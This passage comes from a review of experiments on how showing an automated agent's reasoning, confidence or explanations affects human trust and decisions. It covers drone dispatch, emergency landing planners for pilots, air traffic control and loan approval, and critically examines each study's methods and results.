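| High, highly confident | 93% | 67% | about 90% | 90% |

When the label was "highly confident", the students' own judgement did not improve their performance. With the low display, it lowered their performance by about four percentage points because they rejected too much good advice. Having a person in the loop helped only on missions where the agent was unsure.

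The labels made people more or less likely to agree with the agent, but did not make them measurably better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to check the agent's working when they needed to, but the labels affected accuracy about the same with either display.

In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment with pilots dealing with icing, displaying the system's confidence reduced over-reliance on its advice. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. That rule would not work for advice labelled 60%, which is still more likely to be right than wrong.

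The Australian label's lack of benefit does not contradict the dispatch experiments in which uncertainty information seemed to help. Those displays showed the operator what was unknown, such as how much fog would slow a vehicle. The label only rated the recommendation as a whole, without indicating where to look for the error.

### Who uses the extra information?

If people ignore information they did not ask for, letting them request it might help. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in both of their 2025 experiments by letting students choose between the low and high displays for each mission. The students chose the high display on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although doing so carried no penalty. In the larger experiment, 21 of the 88 students never chose it. Students in the smaller experiment chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult,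 which suggests they had some sense of when they needed it. Being able to choose did not improve accuracy over either fixed display.

Practice seems to matter more. In the larger experiment, the high display gave no advantage in sensitivity during the first 50 missions, but in the last 50, students who had it had higher sensitivity than those with the low display (d = 0.60). The two groups were different people, and nobody had reached a plateau by the end. Still, the result suggests that short experiments underestimate how much seeing the agent's working could help someone who uses it every day.

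Operators' ability to concentrate may also matter. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy for people who were better at controlling their attention, but not for those who were worse at it. An average gain across all participants can hide a group that gets no benefit, which matters to an employer who cannot choose operators by their attention scores.

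### Is it the information or the advice that helps?

In all these experiments the extra information came with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, varied the two separately. Their 142 students saw no extra information, the medium charts or the high charts, and each completed one block of 60 missions with recommendations and another without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

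Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. The researchers had expected the charts to help most when there was no recommendation, but the charts improved accuracy only when there was one. The overall test of whether the charts' effect depended on recommendations was not significant (p = .28), so the result is better read as a failure to find the predicted effect than as proof of the opposite one.

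Students correctly judged whether the charts were accurate 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% of the time with one. They may have read the charts a little more closely when they had to decide alone, but the difference is too small to justify withholding recommendations.

The study also qualifies the laboratory's findings on speed, because students decided faster with the high charts than with the medium ones, but fastest with no charts at all. Correct decisions took 15.7 seconds with the high charts, 19.9 with the medium ones and 14.2 with none. The medium charts give the agent's totals but leave the user to work out how it reached them. Trust was also higher with the high charts than with the medium ones (2.57 against 2.14 out of 5). Students with charts also had to judge the charts' accuracy, which may account for much of the extra time they took compared with the group without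 charts.

### Complacency in the convoy experiments

The convoy experiments described earlier are also relevant to wrong advice, because they were designed to study complacency. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) changed what the operator's map showed between the two experiments.

In the first study, the map marked possible hazards only on the current route. Operators could not judge the proposed detour for themselves and had little information about it besides the agent's reason, which may be why the reason made them less complacent. Wright and colleagues argue that complacency returned because the report's age was ambiguous, and they found that trust calibration worsened along with performance.

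In the second experiment, the map marked hazards on both routes, and the agent's reasons made little difference. Wright and colleagues suggest that better information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm done by ambiguous details in the agent's explanation. They base this on a comparison of two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied both the map and the explanation.

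The Australian results fit this account reasonably well. The map there also contained everything operators needed to catch an error, and showing them the agent's working did little to help them catch more. An explanation may therefore be most useful against bad advice when it tells operators something they cannot see for themselves.

### From simulated drones to commercial fleets

Surveillance with several drones also brings a heavy workload. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite simulated missions in which an operator with four vehicles was overloaded most of the time. They also cite evidence that a high workload can lead people to use automation even when they have little trust in it, which is another reason not to infer trust from accepted advice.

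Their own experiment, with 41 participants, compared four levels of autonomy: the person did everything by hand, the drones gave advice, the drones asked for consent, or the drones acted unless the person vetoed the action. It varied how much the drones could do without permission, not how much of their reasoning they showed, so it belongs to a different line of research. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded six people as outliers on measures of trust and distrust, which narrows the range of attitudes the results can describe.

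No published controlled experiment appears to have tested how the information an agent shows the staff of a commercial driverless fleet affects their decisions. Their work also differs from the dispatch task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, says its cars drive themselves and contact remote staff when a situation is ambiguous. The staff look at the camera views and answer a question or suggest a path, while the car's software remains in control of the driving.

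In the experiments, an agent made recommendations and a person accepted or rejected them. Here, staff give the advice and the car's software decides whether to use it, so the experiments' acceptance and rejection rates cannot be applied to the staff's job. A useful test would vary how much of the car's interpretation of the scene staff can see, and check whether their answers become more accurate or only match that interpretation more often.

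## Do pilots trust and use an emergency landing planner more when it explains itself?

In most of the vehicle-dispatch experiments, students made the decisions. Two experiments for NASA and the US Air Force instead had airline pilots choose where to land when an aircraft cannot reach its planned airport, a task closer to their own work. The pilots worked with NASA's Emergency Landing Planner in the first experiment and with the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a ground-based system derived from it, in the second. In both, the researchers varied how much of the planner's assessment the screen showed.

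### How the planner ranks runways

NASA built the Emergency Landing Planner for crews whose aircraft is damaged or has a system failure. As Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues explain in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, the software places about 1,000 points in the surrounding airspace, including the aircraft's position and an approach point for every runway in range. It links each point to its 100 nearest neighbours, giving 100,000 possible legs, and estimates the chance of flying each leg successfully. A search algorithm then looks for the least risky routes. The crew gets a ranked list of runways in under six seconds, and the planner can repeat the calculation if the weather changes or something else fails.

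The planner estimates the risk of flying to each runway and landing there, based on the weather and distance on the way, the cloud ceiling and visibility on the approach, the number of people living under the flight path, the length and width of the runway, and the wind across it. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, describe the resulting figure as the expected loss of life among passengers, crew and people on the ground. Damage to the aircraft changes the ranking of runways, because an aircraft that must keep up a high airspeed needs a longer runway or a strong headwind, and one that can barely bank to the right will struggle with a crosswind from that side.

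In 2010, NASA tested the planner in a full-motion simulator with five crews of airline pilots. The crews flew some flights with the planner and others with simpler aids, such as a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length. In bad weather, they generally decided faster with the planner. A few of the hardest cases took more than 20 minutes with the simple list and four or five with the planner.

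Several crews picked a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs that the planner ranked low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind, and almost all of them crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a headwind, and crews who chose it generally landed safely.

The cockpit screen at the time had room only for two-letter codes, such as RL for a runway-length problem. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) suggest that the crews might have avoided the dangerous runways if the display had made the risk clearer. Meuleau and colleagues concluded instead that airlines should train pilots to favour good wind and weather over a long runway. The simulator test did not vary the explanations, so it cannot show which remedy would work better.

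Pilots asked for more explanation. Dao and colleagues collected questionnaires from 35 airline pilots who used the planner at a ground station. In 27% of trials, the pilots did not report understanding why the planner ranked its top recommendation first. One wrote that there was "no clue why the recommendations were picked", and another wanted to know why the planner had passed over the closest airport. The script required pilots to end up with the top recommendation, so the study cannot show whether a better explanation would have changed their choices.

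### Three versions of one diversion

Ho and colleagues compared three displays, called Control, Value and Logic. The table shows how each would present the same runway, using sample wording combined from different parts of their report.

| Display | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control (basic data) | Runway length, distance, type of approach, weather report, airport facilities and a map of the route | The pilot has to judge the risk from the data |
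| Value (adds success probability) | The planner's estimate of the chance of landing | 34%, in red, which counts as "unacceptable" |
| Logic (adds reasons) | A rating for each stage of the flight, with a reason | En route: good. Approach: excellent. Runway: unacceptable, because the crosswind is too strong for a safe landing |

The 34% is the chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. It does not imply a 66% chance of crashing, because a pilot who gives up on an approach can try again or go elsewhere. Ho and colleagues explained this to the pilots during training. The reasons came from the planner's risk figures for each stage, so they reflected the calculation behind the percentage.

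In the SAT model, the success probability belongs to Level 3 and the reasons to Level 2. Unlike Mercado and colleagues, Ho and colleagues added the probability before the reasons, so their middle display is close to the combination of Levels 1 and 3 that Chen and colleagues had suggested for operators short of time.

The Control display hid the planner's ranking, which affects every comparison with that display. The planner normally lists runways from least to most risky, but Ho and colleagues shuffled the list because they wanted the pilots to produce their own ranking. Pilots using the Control display knew they were seeing the planner's top five options but not which one it had put first. The percentages on the Value display showed the order, so moving from Control to Value revealed the advice itself. Only the move from Value to Logic added an explanation to advice that the pilots could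 already see.

### Trust in the 2014 experiment

Twelve airline pilots, two of them recently retired, worked through six scenarios around Denver, two with each display. They used PowerPoint slides instead of a simulator, had no time limit and thought aloud. In each scenario, they rated the safety of five diversions on the planner's scale, from "excellent" to "unacceptable", then ranked the five from best to worst.

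After using each display, the pilots rated statements about the planner, including one about whether they would feel comfortable relying on its recommendations in future. Their total trust scores rose from Control to Value to Logic (F(2,22) = 4.92, p < .05), but only Control and Logic differed reliably from each other in follow-up tests. The first dispatch experiment had produced the same pattern.

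Pilots' ratings differed reliably on two of the individual statements. When the planner gave its full reasons, pilots were more comfortable about relying on it in future and more inclined to want it with them for a very hard task. The difference on the statement closest to actual reliance, about following the top recommendation without hesitation, was not quite statistically significant (p = .068).

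The pilots' transparency ratings did not differ significantly across the three displays, F(2,22) = 1.34. Ho and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the pilots answered after each display and could not yet compare all three. That may be right, but the pilots also rated trust at those moments, and their trust ratings did differ.

Pilots who gave the planner higher trust scores also rated it as more transparent (r = .48, p < .01), and Ho and colleagues take this as confirmation that trust and transparency are related. A correlation of that size would not be significant with 12 independent pairs of scores, so they apparently counted each pilot's three sets of ratings as separate observations. The correlation could also come from pilots who liked the planner and gave it high marks for everything.

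Agreement with the planner's safety ratings rose too, F(2,22) = 4.05, and again only Control and Logic differed reliably. Agreement stayed fairly low even with the full reasons. Some pilots judged a diversion by whether they personally could fly it, and the pilots as a group were less cautious than the planner. The rise is hard to interpret because the fuller displays showed the planner's rating in colour, so pilots may have understood the risk better or may only have copied the rating.

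All 12 pilots preferred the display with reasons. One said it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". Workload and the pilots' confidence in their own choices did not differ significantly between the displays.

### When the planner lacked key facts

In three of the six scenarios, the pilots and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilots had a fact that was missing from the planner's data, such as a passenger's serious illness or a shattered windshield. This version of the planner did not account for the facilities at each airport, so it could favour the safest runway even if there was no hospital nearby for the sick passenger.

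Ho and colleagues measured how closely each pilot's ranking of the five diversions matched the planner's. A score of 1 means the rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Scenario | Basic data | Adds success probability | Adds reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the relevant facts | .50 | .78 | .75 |
| Planner lacked a key fact | .20 | .16 | .42 |
| All scenarios | .34 | .47 | .58 |

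Across all scenarios, the pilots agreed more with the planner's rankings as transparency increased, but not significantly. They agreed significantly less when the planner lacked a key fact (.26 on average) than when it did not (.67). Evidently they noticed that something was missing and departed from the planner's ranking.

In the scenarios with a missing fact, however, agreement rose from .20 with the basic data to .42 with the full reasons. The increase was not significant, F(2,22) = 0.73, but it led Ho and colleagues to raise the possibility of over-trust. They write that the explanation "may have been too convincing". A stage-by-stage account of wind, cloud and runway length can be correct and still draw attention away from the sick passenger.

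Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared individual pilots' rankings with a pooled ranking from all 12 pilots, which they labelled the view of subject matter experts. In the scenarios with a missing fact, the match with the pooled ranking fell from about .72 with the basic data to .65 with the success probability and .48 with the reasons, as the pilots moved closer to the planner. This fall was not significant either, and the pooled ranking is a poor benchmark because it includes each pilot's own ranking.

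There are less worrying explanations. Each pilot saw only two scenarios with each display, possibly both of the same type, so pilots faced different emergencies when they saw the full reasons. In some of those emergencies, the best answer may have been closer to the planner's order. Pilots also disagreed about how much hospitals or repair shops should matter. Some agreement with the planner is also harmless. For example, a pilot can move the airport with the best hospital to the top and still put the runway in the thunderstorm last.

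After each scenario, the pilots rated how confident they were that the planner had given them appropriate diversions. Their confidence was no lower when the planner lacked a key fact, F(1,11) = 0.10, which is another reason for concern. Ho and colleagues conclude that sharing the planner's reasoning can help operators place appropriate trust in it. To support that, the study would need to show that trust fell when a fact was missing, but the pilots filled in the trust questionnaire only once per display, often after one scenario of each type.

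### Six aircraft and little time

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a more realistic setting. NASA was studying whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots if someone on the ground helped in emergencies. Twelve airline pilots, nearly all with more than 10,000 hours of flying, played the ground operator at a simulated control station. In each of six scenarios, each pilot had to find new landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure, making 36 decisions in all.

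The planner's best option had an 80–100% chance of a successful landing at the first attempt for half of the aircraft, and a 40–65% chance for the other half. The three displays were much the same as before, except that the basic display now named the planner's recommended runway, so the pilots could see the advice in every condition.

Trust again differed between displays (F(2,22) = 4.39, p < .05). It was lowest with the basic display and highest with the full reasons. A companion analysis of the same experiment found that pilots gave the basic display lower scores when they had already used one of the others, so part of the difference may come from disappointment at losing information. The researchers adjusted for display order in their main test, but a pilot who had used only the basic display might trust the planner more than these scores suggest.

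The computer also logged what the pilots did before they decided. They could verify the recommendation by opening the weather broadcast or approach chart behind it, or explore other airports by asking for the planner's assessment of them or looking up their weather.

| Behaviour | Basic display | With success probability, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, low-risk aircraft | about 62% | 28–34% |
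| Verified, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

Verification fell significantly with the fuller displays (p = .015). Exploration also fell significantly for low-risk aircraft (p = .018), but it did not fall at all for high-risk aircraft. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots believed the planner's risk estimate but did not believe that it had found the best available runway.

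Nearly all of this change came from showing the success probability. Adding the reasons had no further visible effect, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no role in the pilots' decisions to verify or explore. The trust scores still give mild encouragement to designers who want to explain the planner's calculation.

Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that the pilots also accepted more recommendations as transparency increased, but their test found no significant effect (p > .10). The pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations depending on the condition, which left little room for an increase.

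The paper is also inconsistent about risk. In the results, acceptance rises with risk, but the discussion gives lower acceptance rates for high-risk aircraft (73–86%) than for low-risk ones (79–95%). The discussion's version is more plausible because it fits the finding that pilots explored more for high-risk aircraft.

The reasons may still have mattered. For high-risk aircraft, six of the 12 pilots accepted every recommendation when they saw only the success probability, but just two did when they also saw the reasons. Perhaps pilots find a specific problem, such as a crosswind, easier to dispute than a probability. With so few pilots, the evidence is weak.

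### Is less checking a gain or a risk?

Neither experiment shows that explanations led to better landing decisions, because neither scored the pilots' choices against an independent standard. In 2014, Ho and colleagues compared the choices with the planner's ranking and with the pooled ranking of the same pilots. The 2016 experiment compared them with the planner's recommendation, whether it was good or bad. The 2010 simulator test did record whether crews landed or crashed, so a similar test with different explanations would be a natural way to find out whether explanations improve landing decisions.

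Even without outcome data, we can use the logs to check whether the pilots cut back on exploring where it made sense to. Exploring is worthwhile only if a better runway might exist. If the planner gives its first choice a probability p of success, another runway can improve on it by at most 1 − p. That limit is at most 20 percentage points for the low-risk aircraft, and often much less, but between 35 and 60 points for the high-risk aircraft. Pilots who could see p halved their exploring for the low-risk aircraft and kept it up for the high-risk ones, as someone with six aircraft and little time should.

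The fall in verification is harder to defend. Verification tests whether the success probability is correct, and showing pilots the probability does not make it more accurate. Some of the fall may be harmless, since pilots with the basic display had to open the weather broadcast just to learn how risky the landing was, and pilots who can see the probability do not. But pilots who skip the broadcast could also miss that the planner has misjudged the wind.

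Pilots verified the recommendation for about four aircraft in six with the basic display and about two in six with the fuller displays. Suppose the planner occasionally makes a mistake that anyone who opened the source data would spot, and that these mistakes are equally common among the recommendations pilots verify and those they don't. By this rough calculation, pilots would miss about a third of the mistakes with the basic display and about two thirds with the fuller ones. If mistakes are very rare, the time saved could easily outweigh the extra missed mistakes.

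The planner did have flaws of this kind. After the simulator test, Meuleau and colleagues found that it underestimated the danger of crosswinds for an aircraft with a damaged rudder. It also gave too little weight to high touchdown speeds, which can burst the tyres, and ignored rough ground near the approach, which the pilots had considered. Exploring might not expose such flaws, because the planner uses the same risk model to assess any other airport the pilot asks about.

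Loft and colleagues also saw less checking and no change in accuracy in their dispatch experiment. This is mildly reassuring, but their participants could see everything relevant on the map. The direct test for a landing planner would be to plant errors in some of its success probabilities and count how many of those errors pilots catch with each display.

### Giving the planner the missing facts

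The planner's data remain incomplete even when it explains itself. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tried a version that let the operator correct the planner's priorities. The operator first selected the type of emergency. For a medical emergency, the planner gave more weight to flying time and the distance from the airport to a hospital, and a table showed these factors and their weights. In one example, it recommended Cheyenne over Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft but further from trauma care than Cheyenne, which had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who disagreed with the weights could change them and run the planner again.

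This addresses the problem in the 2014 scenarios more directly than an explanation could. It is also a working example of the two-way exchange that Chen and her co-authors added to the SAT model in 2018.

Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the ground station with and without the new features, looking after up to 30 aircraft at a time. They were more confident that they had chosen appropriate diversions with the features (7.8 on a nine-point scale) than without them (6.3; p = .01). Their willingness to rely on the planner's recommendation without hesitation hardly differed (5.7 with the features, 5.2 without). All six preferred the new version.

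It would be good if operators became more confident in their own choices without becoming more willing to defer to the planner, provided those choices were sound, but the questionnaires cannot show whether they were. The new version also changed several other things, including electronic checklists that divided the work between the operator and the software, so the table of weights may have had little to do with the gain in confidence. Both versions gave reasons for the recommended airport, so the experiment did not compare having an explanation with having none.

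### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers face a related decision when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. An agent can suggest a new heading for one of them, and the controller can accept the suggestion, change it or find another solution.

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested such an agent with 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden and got usable data from 32. The simplest display showed the suggested heading as a line. A second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The third also explained the suggestion in words, including the target distance between the two aircraft.

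The researchers expected controllers to respond better to the more transparent displays. They found no overall effect of transparency on acceptance, agreement, workload or response time, though the data leaned slightly towards lower acceptance with more transparency.

Westin and colleagues think the explanation helped controllers see when the agent's plan differed from their own habits. Controllers vary in how much space they like to leave between aircraft. For one traffic situation in the Italian simulation, Westin and colleagues grouped controllers by how close their usual margin was to the agent's target. With the fullest display, controllers whose margin was similar typically left the agent's plan as it was, while the others typically changed the distance by about 2.6 nautical miles. The two groups differed in the same direction with the simpler displays, but not significantly.

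This result comes from one of many comparisons in the study, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. It suggests why transparency might raise acceptance for some people and lower it for others, leaving little change on average. It also shows why acceptance is a bad target for designers. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help controllers decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject it.

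In design guidelines from the same project, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) recommend explanations mainly for cases where the controller and the system would solve a problem differently. They see little need for an explanation when the system's advice matches the controller's style. That makes sense for smooth cooperation but is riskier for catching errors, because an agent that copies a controller's habits may also copy the mistakes, and the controller would have no disagreement to prompt a second look. Cocchioni and colleagues also warn that imitating individual controllers could make the system as a whole perform worse.

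Smaller studies have given similar results. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* compared a group that saw the variables behind the agent's advice with one that had to infer them from the display. The groups did not differ significantly in acceptance or workload, but with 16 participants in total, only a very large difference would have been detectable. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, nine trainee controllers used two versions of a display differently, and they accepted advice more often when it matched their own way of solving conflicts.

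Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) got a more positive result when they tested an agent that suggested solutions to traffic conflicts, together with a display of the traffic's vertical situation. Both aids improved the performance and situation awareness of novices and professionals, even though the agent was sometimes wrong. Such a display shows controllers the traffic itself and also helps them make sense of the agent's advice. That fits the second convoy experiment, where the agent's reasons helped less when the map was fuller.

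### Support before the emergency

Recent work with pilots has questioned whether an explained recommendation is the right kind of help. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, argue that a recommendation encourages pilots to reason backwards, starting from the suggested airport and looking for reasons to accept it. Pilots are trained instead to collect the facts, list the options and weigh the risks before deciding.

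Zhang and colleagues built a system that runs throughout a normal flight and marks possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, without recommending any of the airports. The pilot is therefore already familiar with the options when something goes wrong. The researchers tested this continuous support with 32 professional pilots in realistic diversion scenarios, comparing it with ordinary recommendations, a combination of the two, and a system without AI.

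Continuous support helped the pilots consider factors outside the system's data, which is where the 2014 planner failed. Combined with recommendations, it also led to faster decisions. The researchers had expected continuous support to take more time when used alone, and to reduce over-reliance. They also note that pilots' forward reasoning can still break down. Because the experiment compared kinds of support, it does not show what effect more or less explanation would have. Even the recommendation-only version used colours to mark the criteria an airport failed to meet.

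Pilots' general attitudes to AI are mixed. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 220 pilots in which 52% trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, 29% were neutral and 19% did not trust it. A larger share, 73%, believed that AI could make accurate and timely decisions, so some pilots evidently think AI can be accurate but still hesitate to trust it in the cockpit.

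The survey's introduction gave ground-proximity warnings as an example of AI that pilots already use. These systems have a long safety record and warn the crew of one danger. A pilot who had them in mind when answering may feel differently about software that chooses an airport.

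## Do explanations improve lending decisions in controlled experiments?

Decisions are easier to score in lending than in the landing experiments. Old loan records contain the outcome of each application, so an experimenter can hide it, show a participant the application with a model's prediction, and count the correct decisions. The agent is a statistical model, and the operator is usually a member of the public recruited online. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment with working loan officers, and Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2025), tested explanations on consumers.

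An experiment that tests the effect of an explanation needs a group that sees the prediction without it. Suppose people make the right decision 60% of the time with the loan application alone, 68% with the prediction added, and 69% with both the prediction and an explanation. The prediction adds eight percentage points and the explanation adds one. Without the middle group, researchers could attribute all nine points to the explanation.

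The timing of the advice also matters. In a two-stage design, participants first decide alone, then see the model's advice and can change their answer. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used this design for loan approval and asked participants at each stage how confident they were and which three facts had influenced them most, so the experimenter could see who changed their mind and why. However, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites warnings that apparent gains from this design may only mean that people moved towards the advice, including wrong advice. Participants in that study saw everything at once, which is closer to how many real systems work but makes it harder to separate their judgement from the model's influence.

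### Four ways to explain one rejection

Anna, an invented applicant, earns £2,600 a month, rents her home and wants to borrow £14,000. She missed two repayments last year. The model gives her a 35% chance of being a good borrower and recommends rejection. Cau and Spano tested four styles of explanation, which might look like this for Anna.

| Style | What it shows | Anna's explanation |
|---|---|---|
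| Feature importance | How far each fact moved the prediction | The average applicant scores 70%. Missed repayments take off 30 points and the loan size 12; income adds 5 and renting 2 |
| Example-based | Similar past applicants and the model's prediction for each | Of the three applicants most like Anna, the model rejected two and approved one |
| Rule-based | An if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction | Reject anyone who missed a repayment last year and wants more than £12,000 |
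| Counterfactual | Changes that would reverse the prediction | Approve if Anna had missed no repayments, or if she wanted £8,000 and earned £3,000 |

Feature importance is the most widely studied style. Cau and Spano produced theirs with a method called SHAP, in which the contributions add up to the prediction: 70 − 30 − 12 + 5 + 2 = 35. To find what the missed repayments contribute, SHAP adds the facts about Anna one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction changes when the missed repayments are added. Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of Anna's data and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula only approximates the model's behaviour near Anna, so the same fact can have a different weight for another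 applicant.

A rule's precision is how often applicants who fit it get the same prediction, and Cau and Spano required at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of applicants who fit it. A precise rule with very low coverage describes Anna's case well but explains little about how the model treats other applicants.

The example-based and counterfactual displays in the experiment looked almost identical. Each was a table of three other applicants that highlighted where their values differed from the current applicant's. The examples were real people from the model's training data, while the counterfactuals were artificial applicants created to get the opposite prediction.

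All four explanation styles describe the model, but none directly shows whether the model is right about Anna. If the model gives too much weight to old missed repayments, the explanations may reveal that weight, but the participant needs some other reason to think it is excessive. Operators in the first dispatch experiments had such reasons in their messages, but a member of the public who sees the same facts about Anna as the model usually has none.

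Cau and Spano take a study by Chromik and colleagues (2021) to suggest that people can also overestimate how well they understand SHAP explanations of single predictions. In the study, 40 people in moderated sessions and another 107 online tried to work out a model's general behaviour from such explanations.

### Loan approval with all four styles

Cau and Spano divided 288 people from Prolific, an online recruitment site, into six groups. One group saw only the application, with eleven facts about the applicant. A second also saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four each saw all of this plus one style of explanation. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided on eight more without it. Participants had little experience of lending and rated their familiarity with the task at 1.8 out of 5.

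Participants' answers counted as correct when they matched the accept-or-reject decisions recorded in a public dataset. A match with the recorded decision is easier to check than whether a borrower would have repaid, but it is a less useful test of lending.

The model was 83% accurate on its test data, and the screen displayed that figure, but it was right on only five of the eight applications in the experiment (62.5%). Cau and Spano chose the cases this way to see whether people would rely on the model too much.

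Participants who saw the model's predictions were right on only about 52% of applications. Half of the applications deserved approval. Tossing a coin would have scored 50% on average, and following the model every time would have scored 62.5%. The table averages the rates that Cau and Spano give for each application.

| Model's confidence | Model's advice | Applications | People who followed it | People who decided correctly |
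|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| High | Wrong | 2 | 79% | 21% |
| Low | Right | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| Low | Wrong | 1 | 72% | 28% |
| All | | 8 | 72% | 52% |

Overall, people accepted about 69% of the right recommendations and 77% of the wrong ones, so they were slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart. They had the same facts as the model, and an applicant whose record misleads a model can easily mislead a person too, so this result does not necessarily mean they were careless.

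The confidence figures made things worse. People followed the advice on 84% of applications when the model's confidence was high and 61% when it was low, and they rated the high-confidence cases as easier (3.3 against 3.7 on a seven-point difficulty scale). But on these eight applications, the model was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones, so anyone who relied on the figures trusted the model more when it was less accurate. In the Australian dispatch experiment, even accurate confidence labels did not improve students' decisions overall.

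Cau and Spano found no reliable difference in accuracy between any two of the six groups, so the experiment detected no gain from the prediction or from any style of explanation. However, each group made only 384 scored decisions. By a rough calculation that treats those decisions as independent, the experiment would often have missed a real difference of less than about 10 percentage points.

The researchers had expected feature importance to work best. Its estimated effect on accuracy was positive (p = .035) but did not meet the .01 threshold they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The result for counterfactuals (p = .015) did not meet it either. These estimates probably compare each condition with the one without AI output, which the paper calls its baseline. If so, they combine the effects of the prediction and the explanation. The abstract's claim that counterfactuals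 "enhanced overall accuracy" is stronger than these results support.

In a more interesting exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano tested whether the effect of counterfactuals depended on whether the model was right. They read the result as a general gain in accuracy, with some confusion when the prediction was correct. Under the usual coding of such a regression, though, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. An explanation with this effect would help people catch errors without putting them off good advice. The effect is also plausible, since a counterfactual can reveal that a rejection depends on a trivial detail. But the result comes from one of many unplanned comparisons, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

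Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance. As in the dispatch follow-up, the least popular display may have been the most useful.

Cau and Spano also asked whether explanations help people who enjoy effortful thinking. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with six statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and split participants at the median score. Among those who saw explanations, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = .47). Analysing the full range of scores did not change this result.

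Both halves said that the applicant's details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Yet the model's confidence strongly affected their decisions, while the explanations had no reliable overall effect on accuracy. People may not know what influences them, or they may rank the explanation highly because it seems a more respectable reason. On high-confidence applications, however, participants ranked the model's output above the explanation.

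The experiment measured reliance but not trust. Participants were offered £2.70 for taking part and just 12 pence for each right decision. A loan officer who could lose a customer or approve a bad debt has much more reason to study an explanation carefully, although Cau and Spano describe the task as high-stakes.

### Adding an expert's knowledge

If an explanation helps only people who can judge it independently, a lender could also give people a way to judge it. Dikmen and Burns tried this in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), using a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, where individuals invest in loans to other individuals. People without expertise invested with the help of an AI assistant, and some also had access to knowledge that expert decision makers had identified.

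Participants with this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and they trusted it less, but their overall investing performance did not change. The fall in trust fits what Chen and colleagues predicted for unreliable agents.

The experiment varied the expert knowledge but not the explanation, so it does not show the separate effect of explaining the assistant's recommendations. Any effect on reliance comes from the added knowledge.

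Dikmen's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more favourable account of what appears to be the same experiment. The 60 participants either had the expert knowledge on a separate display, had it built into the assistant, or did not have it. Both accounts report that people with the knowledge relied less on wrong advice, but the thesis reports better task performance and only a limited effect on their perceptions of the AI. The two accounts may use different measures of performance. With about 20 people in each of the three conditions, the choice of measure or the way of grouping the conditions could easily change the result. The fall in reliance on wrong advice is the safer finding because it appears in both accounts.

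Less over-reliance need not improve overall results, because people who have grown more sceptical may also turn down some good advice.

### What explanations do to people's own judgement

An explanation can change how people think about borrowers even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) studied this with a game that resembles lending. An investor and a borrower each start with 10 units of money. If the investor hands over the 10 units, the borrower receives 20 and can then give up 10 to repay. The investor ends up with 20 if the borrower repays and nothing if not, so investing pays off on average when the chance of repayment is above 50%.

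The 607 participants were all investors. The borrowers came from an earlier study, so their repayment decisions were already on record. For each borrower, participants saw ten characteristics, including competitiveness, patience, gender and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, then ten alone about the same borrowers as in the first round. During the middle round, 301 people also saw a LIME explanation, with a green or red bar for each characteristic, and 306 saw only the prediction. Participants learned how their investments had turned out only at the end.

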